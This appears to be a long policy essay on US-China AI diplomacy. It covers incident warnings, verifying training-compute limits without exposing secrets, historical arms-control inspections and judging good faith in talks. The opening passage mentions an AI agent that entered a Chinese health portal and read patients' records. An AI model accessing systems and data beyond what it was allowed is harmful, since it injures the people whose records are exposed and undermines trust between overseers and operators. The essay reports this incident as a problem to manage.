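China would want to know which patients' records the agent had read, whether anyone still had copies and how to shut the agent out. OpenAI could tell China this without revealing how it built the model. Chinese officials might still suspect that American intelligence had used the agent and then called it an accident. They would have more reason to believe the American account if it arrived before they asked, if the addresses it listed matched their own records, and if OpenAI had already deleted the data.

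The real portal was Australian, and a line between the United States and China would not have helped Australia. Karson and Koh prefer to start with two parties and leave room for others later, because including more at the start would slow the talks and bring in other disputes. In the meantime, the United States and China could each promise to give the same warning, through ordinary diplomatic channels, to any country whose systems their companies' agents enter.

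## Agreeing on verification that does not expose secrets

China could check an American warning about a breach of a Chinese health portal against the portal's own records, but the evidence that Americans had kept a promise about the size of their training runs would be inside American data centres. Verification, or checking that other parties keep an agreement, would require Americans to let someone inspect the data centres or to report what happens there in a form that China could trust.

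Inspectors who confirm that a company is not training a forbidden model may also learn how it trains its permitted ones, and which power line a saboteur would need to cut. This concern is legitimate because a state that is complying with the agreement could reasonably hold it. It also makes a refusal hard to interpret, since a government that turns inspectors away may be cheating or may be protecting something the agreement doesn't cover.

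### Enough access, and too much

In most accounts, rivals fail to limit their weapons because each fears that the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can simply let the other side look. They explain the failure in four steps:

1. An agreement holds only if a cheat would probably be caught. This sets a minimum level of access, which is higher when cheating would pay off quickly or when the banned item resembles a permitted one.
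2. If the other side's spies and satellites already see that much, the agreement needs no inspectors.
3. If they don't, the state has to open up, and inspectors may learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, that side would do better to break the agreement and use what it had learned. This sets a maximum.
4. If the minimum is above the maximum, there is no deal, even though both sides would prefer limits to an arms race.

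Suppose, with invented numbers, that B has ten weapons plants and could hide a violation in any one of them. B would gain 10 by cheating if A missed it and lose 10 if A found it, so A must inspect at least six plants for B to expect a loss from cheating. Keeping the agreement is worth 8 to A, and each plant A sees teaches it something worth 1 in a war, so B can open at most seven without giving A a reason to break the agreement. Six or seven inspections would therefore suit both. If each visit taught A something worth 2, B could safely open only three plants, and no number of inspections would suit both.

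Iraq in the 1990s shows how a state can obstruct inspectors to protect secrets other than banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

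A government may also want to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would show how low its stocks had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. Governments did limit battleships between the wars, because spies could count them from outside the dockyard.

Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on officials' statements about secrecy, but an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always say that inspectors would spy. The Iraqi evidence is stronger than most because it includes captured recordings of Saddam's private meetings.

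### The test-ban talks of 1962 and 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious events. The United States suggested 20 visits a year, and in August 1960 the Soviet Union replied with a proposal of three, according to a chronology in TIME. By the end of 1961 the Soviet Union had resumed testing and withdrawn its offer, saying that the West wanted to send "NATO spies".

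The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, spent five hours with Khrushchev in July 1962. In reports reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he described Khrushchev as "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. Thompson thought Khrushchev probably cared even more about hiding how weak he was. This was Thompson's impression, but Khrushchev had told him that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases.

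Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained the American figures in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). They came from a rule of one inspection for every five unexplained events. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such events a year in the Soviet Union, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and Washington would have accepted a maximum of 20 inspections. Research on detection then let Dean lower the number to between eight and ten.

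Dean gave that figure to Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York the day after the American elections of November 1962. Kuznetsov wanted two or three inspections. Dean recalled answering that three would in practice mean one, because a government would never want to use up its last inspection. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be Dean's offer of two to four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that there had been "some misunderstanding" and that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten.

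Nobody has established what went wrong. Dean's aide confirmed his figures, but the talks were informal and had no interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history. Dean also said that only two of the inspections had to be in areas without earthquakes, and Kuznetsov may have remembered that number. Khrushchev thought he had made a serious concession, and he may have concluded that the Americans demanded more as soon as he met their terms.

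Kennedy had offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, as long as they could confirm they had reached the right place. In February 1963 the United States cut its demand to seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union stayed at two or three, and the two sides still disagreed about how inspections would work.

On 15 July Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept even one inspection. In Harriman's record of the meeting, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev compares American assurances to those of a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, and Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as that person looked away. Yet at the same meeting he offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, ports and airfields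 in agreed zones, but not to missile bases, to guard against surprise attack. In return, the West would have to admit Soviet inspectors. If the offer was sincere, he objected less to the presence of foreign inspectors than to where they might go.

The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without entering each other's territory, and left out underground tests. Western governments had long feared that a treaty without rigorous checks would set a bad precedent, as ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, notes, and the narrower ban avoided that problem. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. It reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

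### Why no calculation settles the number

In a hypothetical year, instruments record 20 ambiguous events and inspectors choose at random which to visit. The table shows the inspectors' chance of finding at least one secret test.

| | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 20 events, one of them a secret test | 15% | 35% |
| Better sensors narrow the suspects to 10, one of them a secret test | 30% | 70% |
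| 20 events, five of them secret tests | 60% | 92% |

Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious sites. But the table shows that sensors can replace some access. Three inspections with good sensors are almost as effective as seven with poor ones.

It does not show which figure to accept. A senator who thinks one secret test could be decisive will find 35% far too low. Another, who believes a new weapon takes a series of tests, may be content with three inspections. The penalty for cheating also matters. If a state would gain 10 from an undiscovered test and lose 100 if discovered, a 15% chance of discovery is enough to deter it, because its expected loss of 15 exceeds its expected gain of 8.5. If it would lose only 20, the expected loss falls to 3 and the test is worth the risk.

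Dean's rule still depended on a judgment, though it looked scientific. Inspecting one event in five at random gives a 20% chance of finding a single violation, and seismology cannot determine whether 20% is enough. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes the same point about the figures three and seven, which he calls political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

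Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification describes how officials used real technical doubts for political ends. For example, a country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a very large cavity. Opponents of a full test ban assumed this would be easy and treated any chance of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard such a cavity would be to dig and hide.

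### Managed access

In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors be allowed to visit any Soviet or American missile site at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept this, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two governments agreed on narrower inspections and on instruments that revealed only a single fact. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, so inspectors did not need to open the missile.

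The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies the same idea to whole buildings. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The other members can stop it only by a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council within 12 hours. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can manage what the inspectors see:

- Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
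- Inspectors may have to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them.
- The state may limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains banned substances or related chemicals.

If the state withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way. A company that covers a machine to protect a trade secret might, for example, let inspectors take a sample from the drain beneath it.

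In a challenge inspection, the inspected state has up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before it must let them into the site. That is long enough to hide documents, but probably not to remove every trace of a nerve agent. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under less strict rules, and industry has come to accept them. Challenge inspections are much less proven, since no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, even after inspectors found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared. A government that requests one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and risks facing a request in return.

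### The Group of Scientific Experts

At the Moscow meeting in July 1963, the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, proposed that scientists from the three countries study how to identify underground tests. Khrushchev said this would be only a polite exchange of views. Thirteen years later, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both blocs worked out how to share earthquake data.

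Their job was to find out what a worldwide network could detect, and they did not have to agree on whether to ban tests. They did the job by running a network. In 1984 stations in more than 30 countries exchanged brief measurements of each event for about two months. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings, which reveal much more about whether an event was an explosion. A third trial began in January 1995 with continuous data from dozens of stations.

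When governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they based its monitoring system largely on this work. The network was still unfinished in October 2006, when North Korea tested a device of less than a kiloton, but stations around the world detected the explosion.

Shared testing reduced the technical disagreement but didn't settle the political one. The treaty, which is still not in force, allows an inspection only if at least 30 of its executive council's 51 members vote for it, so governments would still have to judge how much suspicion justifies one. The experts had useful results in the 1980s, but governments didn't agree on a treaty until after the Cold War. Daley sees the group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, and warns that AI negotiators can't wait 20 years.

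### What can be seen of a training run

Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, expects AI to be hard to govern through formal treaties, partly because there is no effective way to verify them, and prefers informal measures. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI lacks a physical measurement, like a neutron detector's reading, that experts everywhere would accept as evidence of danger. Both points apply more to what a model can do than to how much computation went into training it, since training takes chips and electricity, which people can measure.

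Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. It would give warning without capping anything. Companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask for managed access if something didn't match.

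In an illustration with invented numbers, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would cross the threshold in about 29 days. A cluster that size needs more than 100 megawatts of power, so satellite images could show the building and its cooling equipment, and suppliers would have records of the chips. None of this would show whether the chips were being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

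*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how civilian uses of a technology affect states' willingness to control it. In Daley's summary, it contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and plainly military, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places data centres between the two, because they are as visible as silos but the forbidden work happens alongside ordinary business.

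To tell a training run from other work, a monitor might want to know:

| Evidence | What it shows about the run | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | The largest run that is possible | How much computing power a state could use in a crisis, and where to attack it |
| How busy the chips are | Whether a long, heavy job is under way | How often a company experiments, and how often its equipment fails |
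| Traffic between chips and between sites | Whether they are working on one model | How the company organises its training |
| The training program itself | What the run is for | The company's most valuable methods |

More useful evidence tends to reveal more secrets. Even reports that are harmless individually can reveal secrets when combined. A rival could use a year of them, along with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, to work out when a new model was due. It could also store the reports until it had better AI to analyse them.

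Technical progress would also weaken the threshold. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years a run one eighth the size of the threshold would produce the abilities it was meant to catch. The cluster above could finish that run in under four days. Negotiators could lower the threshold each year, but this would bring more companies under inspection and expose more secrets.

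A developer could also divide the work among several firms. Ten firms with 10,000 chips each would each reach only a tenth of the threshold over those 29 days. If they were building one model, they would have to exchange data constantly. A monitor could notice this, but only by watching network traffic, which is some of the most revealing evidence in the table. A company can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer on each question. Daley therefore treats training computation as an adequate warning sign for the near term, but not as a lasting measure of what AI can do.

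### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can hinder verification. A government that fears what a rival will infer from its data shares less, which leaves the rival less sure that the government is complying. Better analysis can recover some of that certainty, but the same tools extract more secrets from each report, so the first government assumes the worst and restricts access further. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which require more access.

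Suppose the ten plants in the example are data centres, and better analysis makes each visit as informative as two were before. A now needs three visits instead of six. If A also learns secrets worth 1.5 per visit instead of 1, B can safely allow five visits, which leaves more room for agreement than before. But if A learns secrets worth 3 per visit, B can safely allow only two, and no agreement is possible. Better monitoring therefore narrows the room for agreement only when it increases the secrets revealed per visit much more than it increases the ability to detect cheating.

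Satellites are a partial counterexample to Daley's warning. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had by then become good enough to count silos. Those satellites would have flown over the Soviet Union with or without an agreement, so Moscow exposed nothing more by signing. The warning applies best to data that governments hand over or inspectors collect. Better satellite images of power stations and cooling towers should mostly help.

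His argument about domestic opponents has good support in the test-ban debate. The rest is reasoning about a system nobody has built, so how fast the leaks would grow is uncertain.

### Revealing only the answer

Daley proposes "filterability" as the remedy. The inspected state should be able to confirm for itself what monitors collected and kept. The system should also separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than just trusting inspectors to ignore the rest.

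Yonadav Shavit described a way to verify training runs without exposing secrets in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code from which nobody could reconstruct the model. The developer would keep a full record of each declared run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips. The developer would then have to show that each fingerprint came from a declared run by repeating short stretches of that run on a computer both sides trusted.

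Large runs would be easier to catch this way than nuclear tests, because they leave evidence on every chip they use. If a hidden run used 2% of a country's chips, a random sample of 150 chips would include at least one from the run 95% of the time. That holds only if the sample is drawn from every chip the country has and nobody has tampered with the fingerprints. Chips smuggled past the official count would escape detection. American and Chinese officials would also have to trust the hardware, and Chinese regulators already suspect that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors.

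More recent work on minimal disclosure, which Daley cites, measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. This weakens the pessimistic reading of his argument, because it shows that a monitor can sometimes learn less about secrets without learning less about compliance. In the example, if such methods cut what A learned about B's secrets on each visit from 3 to 1, B could again allow seven visits, while A would need only three.

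But an agreement between rival states would require much more than six narrow tasks. A system that can safely answer a question once may leak secrets if a monitor asks it every week, since a year of yes-or-no answers would reveal a company's training schedule. Reporting every three months would leak less, but the 29-day run could be finished and copied before the next report. No protocol can stop intelligence agencies from combining the answers with what they know from other sources.

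Governments could start testing these methods before they agree on any limit, as the seismologists did. American and Chinese engineers could each train a small model whose details they don't mind revealing. One team would try to hide an undeclared training run while the other looked for it, and both would record what sensitive information the search exposed. Daley suggests short rounds of such tests, under rules the two sides set beforehand. Both sides would publish the results and the remaining uncertainty but keep the methods of evasion secret. That would make it harder for sceptics of any AI arms control to present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless, as they tend to do.

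In the meantime they could follow the 1963 test ban treaty and begin with what each can check from outside. A promise to declare every data centre above a certain power supply would need few inspectors, if any. It would not cover the work done inside, just as the treaty did not cover underground explosions.

States also need to agree on what happens after a violation, whatever they choose to monitor. The American think tank NIPP (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on the violations it finds. Daley proposes responses that grow in severity, from closer inspection to the loss of market access. Closer inspection would have to begin within days, while the chips were still running.

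## Telling whether the other side is bargaining in good faith

Monitors can only check promises governments have already made, so during talks negotiators have to judge from the other delegation's conduct whether it wants an agreement and intends to keep one. A government may give up something it can't get back if it trusts a cheat, but it will miss agreements both sides wanted if it suspects cheating everywhere.

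### Negotiating for side effects

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) that governments also negotiate for side effects, meaning results that don't depend on reaching an agreement. Talks can buy time, supply propaganda, reveal what the other side knows or influence a third country. Some side effects are harmless, such as regular contact between officials, which may be useful even if they never sign anything.

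In August 1939 Britain and France sent military missions to Moscow to discuss an alliance against Germany, and each side had reason to call the other insincere. The British admiral, Reginald Drax, travelled by slow ship, had orders not to hurry, and arrived without written authority to negotiate. The Soviet Union was meanwhile talking secretly to Germany, and the two signed a pact on 23 August. The talks with Britain and France probably led Germany to offer the Soviet Union more, whether or not Stalin had begun them for that purpose.

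Trump's November 2026 trip to Asia mostly produced agreements to keep talking, according to KJZZ, and his meeting with Xi and Putin ended with a promise to discuss nuclear risks further. That outcome already serves a leader who wants to look like a peacemaker, though it is barely a start toward a treaty.

In AI talks, a government that expects to be stronger in a year gains from delay, and one that wants to learn how a rival tests its models gains from every technical session. Negotiators can ask what the other side would have gained if the talks collapsed a year from now. A large gain is a reason to set deadlines and exchange equal amounts of information at each meeting, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because a government may want both the agreement and these other benefits.

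### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a state planning to cheat would be unlikely to take because of what it would lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American officials see a 50% chance that China wants only security. Otherwise, it is an exploiter, a state that would use an agreement to get ahead. China then proposes a joint declaration on safe AI. If 80% of security-seeking states and 60% of exploiters would do this, then out of 50 states of each kind, 40 security-seekers and 30 exploiters would make the proposal. The officials should now raise the chance that China wants only security to 40 ÷ 70, or 57%.

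Suppose China instead gives American companies the details of hundreds of software flaws that its own hackers could have used. If 80% of security-seekers but only 10% of exploiters would do this, the chance that China is a security-seeker rises from 50% to 40 ÷ 45, or 89%. Officials who began with more suspicion would also raise their estimates, but to less than 89%.

| Belief beforehand that the other side wants only security | After the declaration | After the disclosure of flaws |
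|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 57% | 89% |

An exploiter willing to sign one declaration will probably sign them all, so seven declarations are probably not independent evidence. If they were, together they would have about the same effect as one disclosure.

How much a government should risk depends on these beliefs. A step that would gain 4 from a security-seeker and lose 6 to an exploiter is worth taking only if the chance of a security-seeker is above 60%. The officials who began at 50% should therefore refuse after the declaration and accept after the disclosure. In the meantime, they could look for a smaller step that would gain 2 from a security-seeker and lose only 1 to an exploiter, perhaps because they can stop it quickly. That step is worth taking if the chance of a security-seeker is above 33%.

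An expensive gesture is weak evidence of good faith unless it would be harder to make for a state that plans to exploit the other side. Trump described his welcome by soldiers, children and crowds at Shenzhen airport as "great respect", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A state planning to exploit the United States could have staged the same welcome just as easily.

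In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by spending resources now, or tie its hands by arranging to face consequences later if it breaks its word. Fearon was writing about threats, but the distinction also applies to promises. For example, a government sinks costs when it spends money on testing its own models and ties its hands when it writes a limit into law.

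In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. NATO feared those divisions because they could lead a surprise attack, so a government planning one would have been foolish to give them up. Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that such gestures persuaded Western leaders that Soviet aims had changed. A sceptic could answer that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the troops, in which case a government that meant to exploit Western trust might have cut them too. The estimate of what such a government would do is the weak point in all these calculations, and officials who disagree about it will draw different lessons from the same gesture.

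### Warning signs

Delegations sometimes behave in ways that suggest they don't want a deal. Most of this behaviour also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New preconditions | Something has changed, perhaps because of your own conduct | Ask what prompted them, and offer a smaller step that doesn't depend on them |
| Delegates who cannot decide anything | Ministries at home still disagree | Keep to technical work, and hold back concessions until someone with authority attends |
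| Talks suspended over an unrelated quarrel | Leaders need to show anger at home | Suspend an equal part of your own duties and say what would restart them |
| Readouts that disagree | Each government writes for its own public | Exchange drafts before publishing |
| Promises never written down | The leaders agreed on an idea but had no time to settle the wording | Propose one sentence, and don't rely on the promise until both sides accept it |

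A new precondition is more suspicious if it appears just as agreement is near and nothing else has changed. In November, new US chip rules would have given China an obvious reason to add one. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced, meaning those rules. If Beijing made such steps a condition for the next AI meeting, Washington could not infer that China had never wanted to meet.

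China and the United States have both suspended talks over other disputes. China broke off arms control consultations in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and the United States postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing in February 2023 because of the Chinese balloon. But China's defence ministry, 国防部 (2026), reported that the two navies held their annual safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, days after the new chip rules. They reviewed their code of conduct for encounters between ships and aircraft and agreed on topics for 2027. China had cancelled these meetings in 2022, so holding them this time is modest evidence that it wanted to keep the chip dispute separate from the navy talks.

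Washington and Beijing still use different names for AI. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting used Trump's term when summarising his remarks and the ordinary word for AI when summarising Xi's. A disagreement like this is harmless because neither government has to do anything differently. A difference between readouts is more worrying when it concerns a duty, such as who must report what.

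A promise with a date, such as the November deadline for the AI dialogue, is easier to judge than one without. If one side delays a meeting, the other can ask for a reason and a new date. One missed date means little, since ministries on either side may not be ready, but a third with no explanation is hard to excuse.

Reciprocal suspension works best when it is proportionate. In the exchange of incident reports for testing tools, X could respond to a missing quarter of reports by withholding that quarter's tools. If X cancelled the whole exchange, Y might see this as a breach rather than a penalty, and retaliate. X should first give Y a few weeks to explain, because the reports may be late for an ordinary reason. The incident channel should stay open throughout.

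Walking away makes sense when the talks do more harm than any likely agreement would do good, for instance because the other side is using them to collect secrets or delay your defences. Bad faith alone is not always a sufficient reason to leave, since an incident channel can be worth keeping even with a government you distrust, because you can compare its warnings with your own records. A delegation should decide before the talks what would make it leave, because officials who have spent two years on a negotiation tend to find reasons to continue.

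### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft of trade secrets the year before. In the weeks before Xi's visit, the US government was openly considering sanctions, and Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for urgent talks.

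*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, is the best-known evidence of a fall. FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China, and saw them break into about 60 networks in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But CrowdStrike, another security company, had reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government were still trying to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies. The first attempt it listed came the day after the announcement.

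FireEye's figures don't show that the agreement caused the fall, because the decline was under way by mid-2014. There are several other explanations:

- Xi was bringing the army under tighter control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients. At the end of 2015 he also moved much of the army's hacking into a new force.
- The American charges and the threat of sanctions had made theft more expensive, and the agreement was a result of the same pressure.
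- China's civilian intelligence service took over some of the work and used quieter methods, so the companies detected fewer break-ins than there were.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that attacks had dropped dramatically after the agreement but that China was by then well outside its terms. The following month American prosecutors charged two men they linked to Chinese intelligence with stealing from dozens of companies, partly by breaking into firms that managed other companies' computers. The prosecutors said the campaign had continued through the years of the agreement. China denied the charges.

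China may never have meant to keep the promise and may only have been waiting for the threat of sanctions to pass. Or it may have cut back sincerely, then lost its reason to continue when the trade war began in 2018. The wording also left room for honest disagreement. A hacker who steals the design of a jet engine may be helping an air force, which the agreement allowed, or an aircraft maker, which it didn't, and outsiders would have to prove which he intended.

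China probably did reduce its most visible commercial theft for about two years, with the agreement as one cause among several. Washington risked little by accepting the promise. It could still impose the sanctions later, and it could detect some violations because the victims were American companies. Its main mistake was not settling who would count the break-ins and what number would qualify as compliance. Two governments that promise not to use AI against each other's hospitals or power grids could settle both questions at the start.

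### The Lima and Shenzhen pledges

Both governments included the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons in their published accounts of the meeting. VOA reported that no written statement includes the broader understanding on military AI that Bessent described to CNBC after Shenzhen.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions that use AI, at least in major operations |
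| American source | White House statement | Interview with the Treasury secretary |
| Chinese account | Contains the same pledge | Says that AI must stay under human control, without mentioning military decisions |
| Reason to break it | Weak | Strong, if faster weapons win battles |

Xi's remarks in Shenzhen about human control, as Xinhua reported them, were much the same as his remarks in September. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Beijing is not known to have confirmed or denied Bessent's version, and the White House did not answer a request for comment before publication.

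Xi may have made a private promise about military operations that Beijing preferred not to publish. Or he may have repeated his general line about human control, and Bessent may have taken it as a military commitment. Bessent had told an audience on 10 November that he expected the two sides to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Chinese text fits the second explanation a little better, but a readout leaves out much of what leaders say.

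The list of officials in the room doesn't settle whether the promise was made in good faith. 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a Taiwanese news report, lists no defence official on either side, and China's defence minister was visiting Italy and Britain that week. Both presidents command their armed forces, so they had the authority to make the promise, but nobody present would have had the job of turning it into orders.

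Bessent's statements, as reported by The Straits Times, support at least two different rules. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general orders an attack and sends 500 drones that choose their own targets, the attack follows the second rule because a human launched it, but breaks the first because no human was involved in choosing the targets. Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

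The Lima text is also narrow, but it is public. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much larger promise because command and control also includes the systems that detect missiles and carry orders. A state could keep the Lima pledge and still use AI to warn its president of an incoming attack, with minutes left to decide how to respond.

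Neither government can inspect the other's command systems to check these pledges. The Lima agreement is still worth something without verification, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war and each side therefore has its own reason to comply. For the same reason, signing it is weak evidence of either side's intentions, since a government trying to exploit the other would have signed it too. The agreement was also useful as a precedent. Jake Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could agree on something about AI.

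Shenzhen is worth much less for now. An army that let its drones act without waiting for a human might gain a decisive advantage in speed, and its rival would find it very hard to prove afterwards that no human was involved. American commanders shouldn't plan on Chinese restraint because of an interview, and Chinese commanders have no better reason to plan on theirs.

Washington could easily find out more by proposing a sentence on human involvement in military operations for the two countries' planned action plan. According to Xinhua, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up this plan for the relationship. If China accepted the sentence, both armies would have a text to follow, though neither could check the other's compliance. If China refused, its reasons might show whether it disputed Bessent's account, feared a trap or merely wanted different wording.

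### How one's own conduct looks

American officials know why their government acts, but Chinese officials see mainly the acts and their timing. On the day Washington tightened its chip rules, three days before the Shenzhen summit, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive "small circles", a complaint Americans could also make about China's new AI organisation in Shanghai.

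The American record on military AI looks no more consistent. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended. A year after Lima, the United States had voted against the UN resolution on human control of nuclear command, though perhaps only because of its other wording. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI talks, but that it did not seem interested. To Beijing, it could look as if Washington wants to talk about AI only when an American model has frightened it.

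The same arithmetic applies when China judges American intentions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese officials initially see a 50% chance that the United States wants only security. They think a security-seeking America would tighten its chip rules days before a summit 30% of the time, and an exploiter would do so 60% of the time. After the United States announces tighter rules at that point, their estimate falls to 15 ÷ 45, or 33%. If they thought both types were equally likely to tighten the rules then, perhaps because Washington had explained its reasons in advance, their estimate would stay at 50%.

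American officials can answer that they had kept export controls out of the AI talks and never promised to stop tightening them. The Nvidia scandal had also made delay politically damaging at home. Even if all this is true, a Chinese official has to consider whether Washington was using friendly talks to cover a policy of containment. Waiting until after the summit might have looked worse, since Xi would have met Trump without knowing that tighter controls were coming.

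China has the same difficulty. At the November briefing, which China's defense ministry (国防部) transcribed, a reporter asked about more than 100 Chinese naval and coast guard vessels reportedly active in the western Pacific, which an American think tank had taken for an unannounced exercise in isolating Taiwan. The spokesman, Chen Xi, called the army's training entirely legitimate. Chinese commanders may regard such movements as routine, but an American who sees them in the same month as a summit will wonder whether the movements or the summit shows what China wants.

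Both governments can keep protecting themselves while they negotiate. Each can tell the other about a new measure shortly before announcing it, say what it does not cover and explain why it could not wait. For chip rules, Washington would have to limit the notice to hours, or buyers would stock up. A government that has just done something alarming also needs to take a step that an insincere government would avoid, more than it needs to make another friendly statement. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in American military AI, but Frudd reports that Congress has not passed them. A law would bind Hegseth and his successors, which Bessent's interview cannot do, and Chinese officials could read it for themselves.
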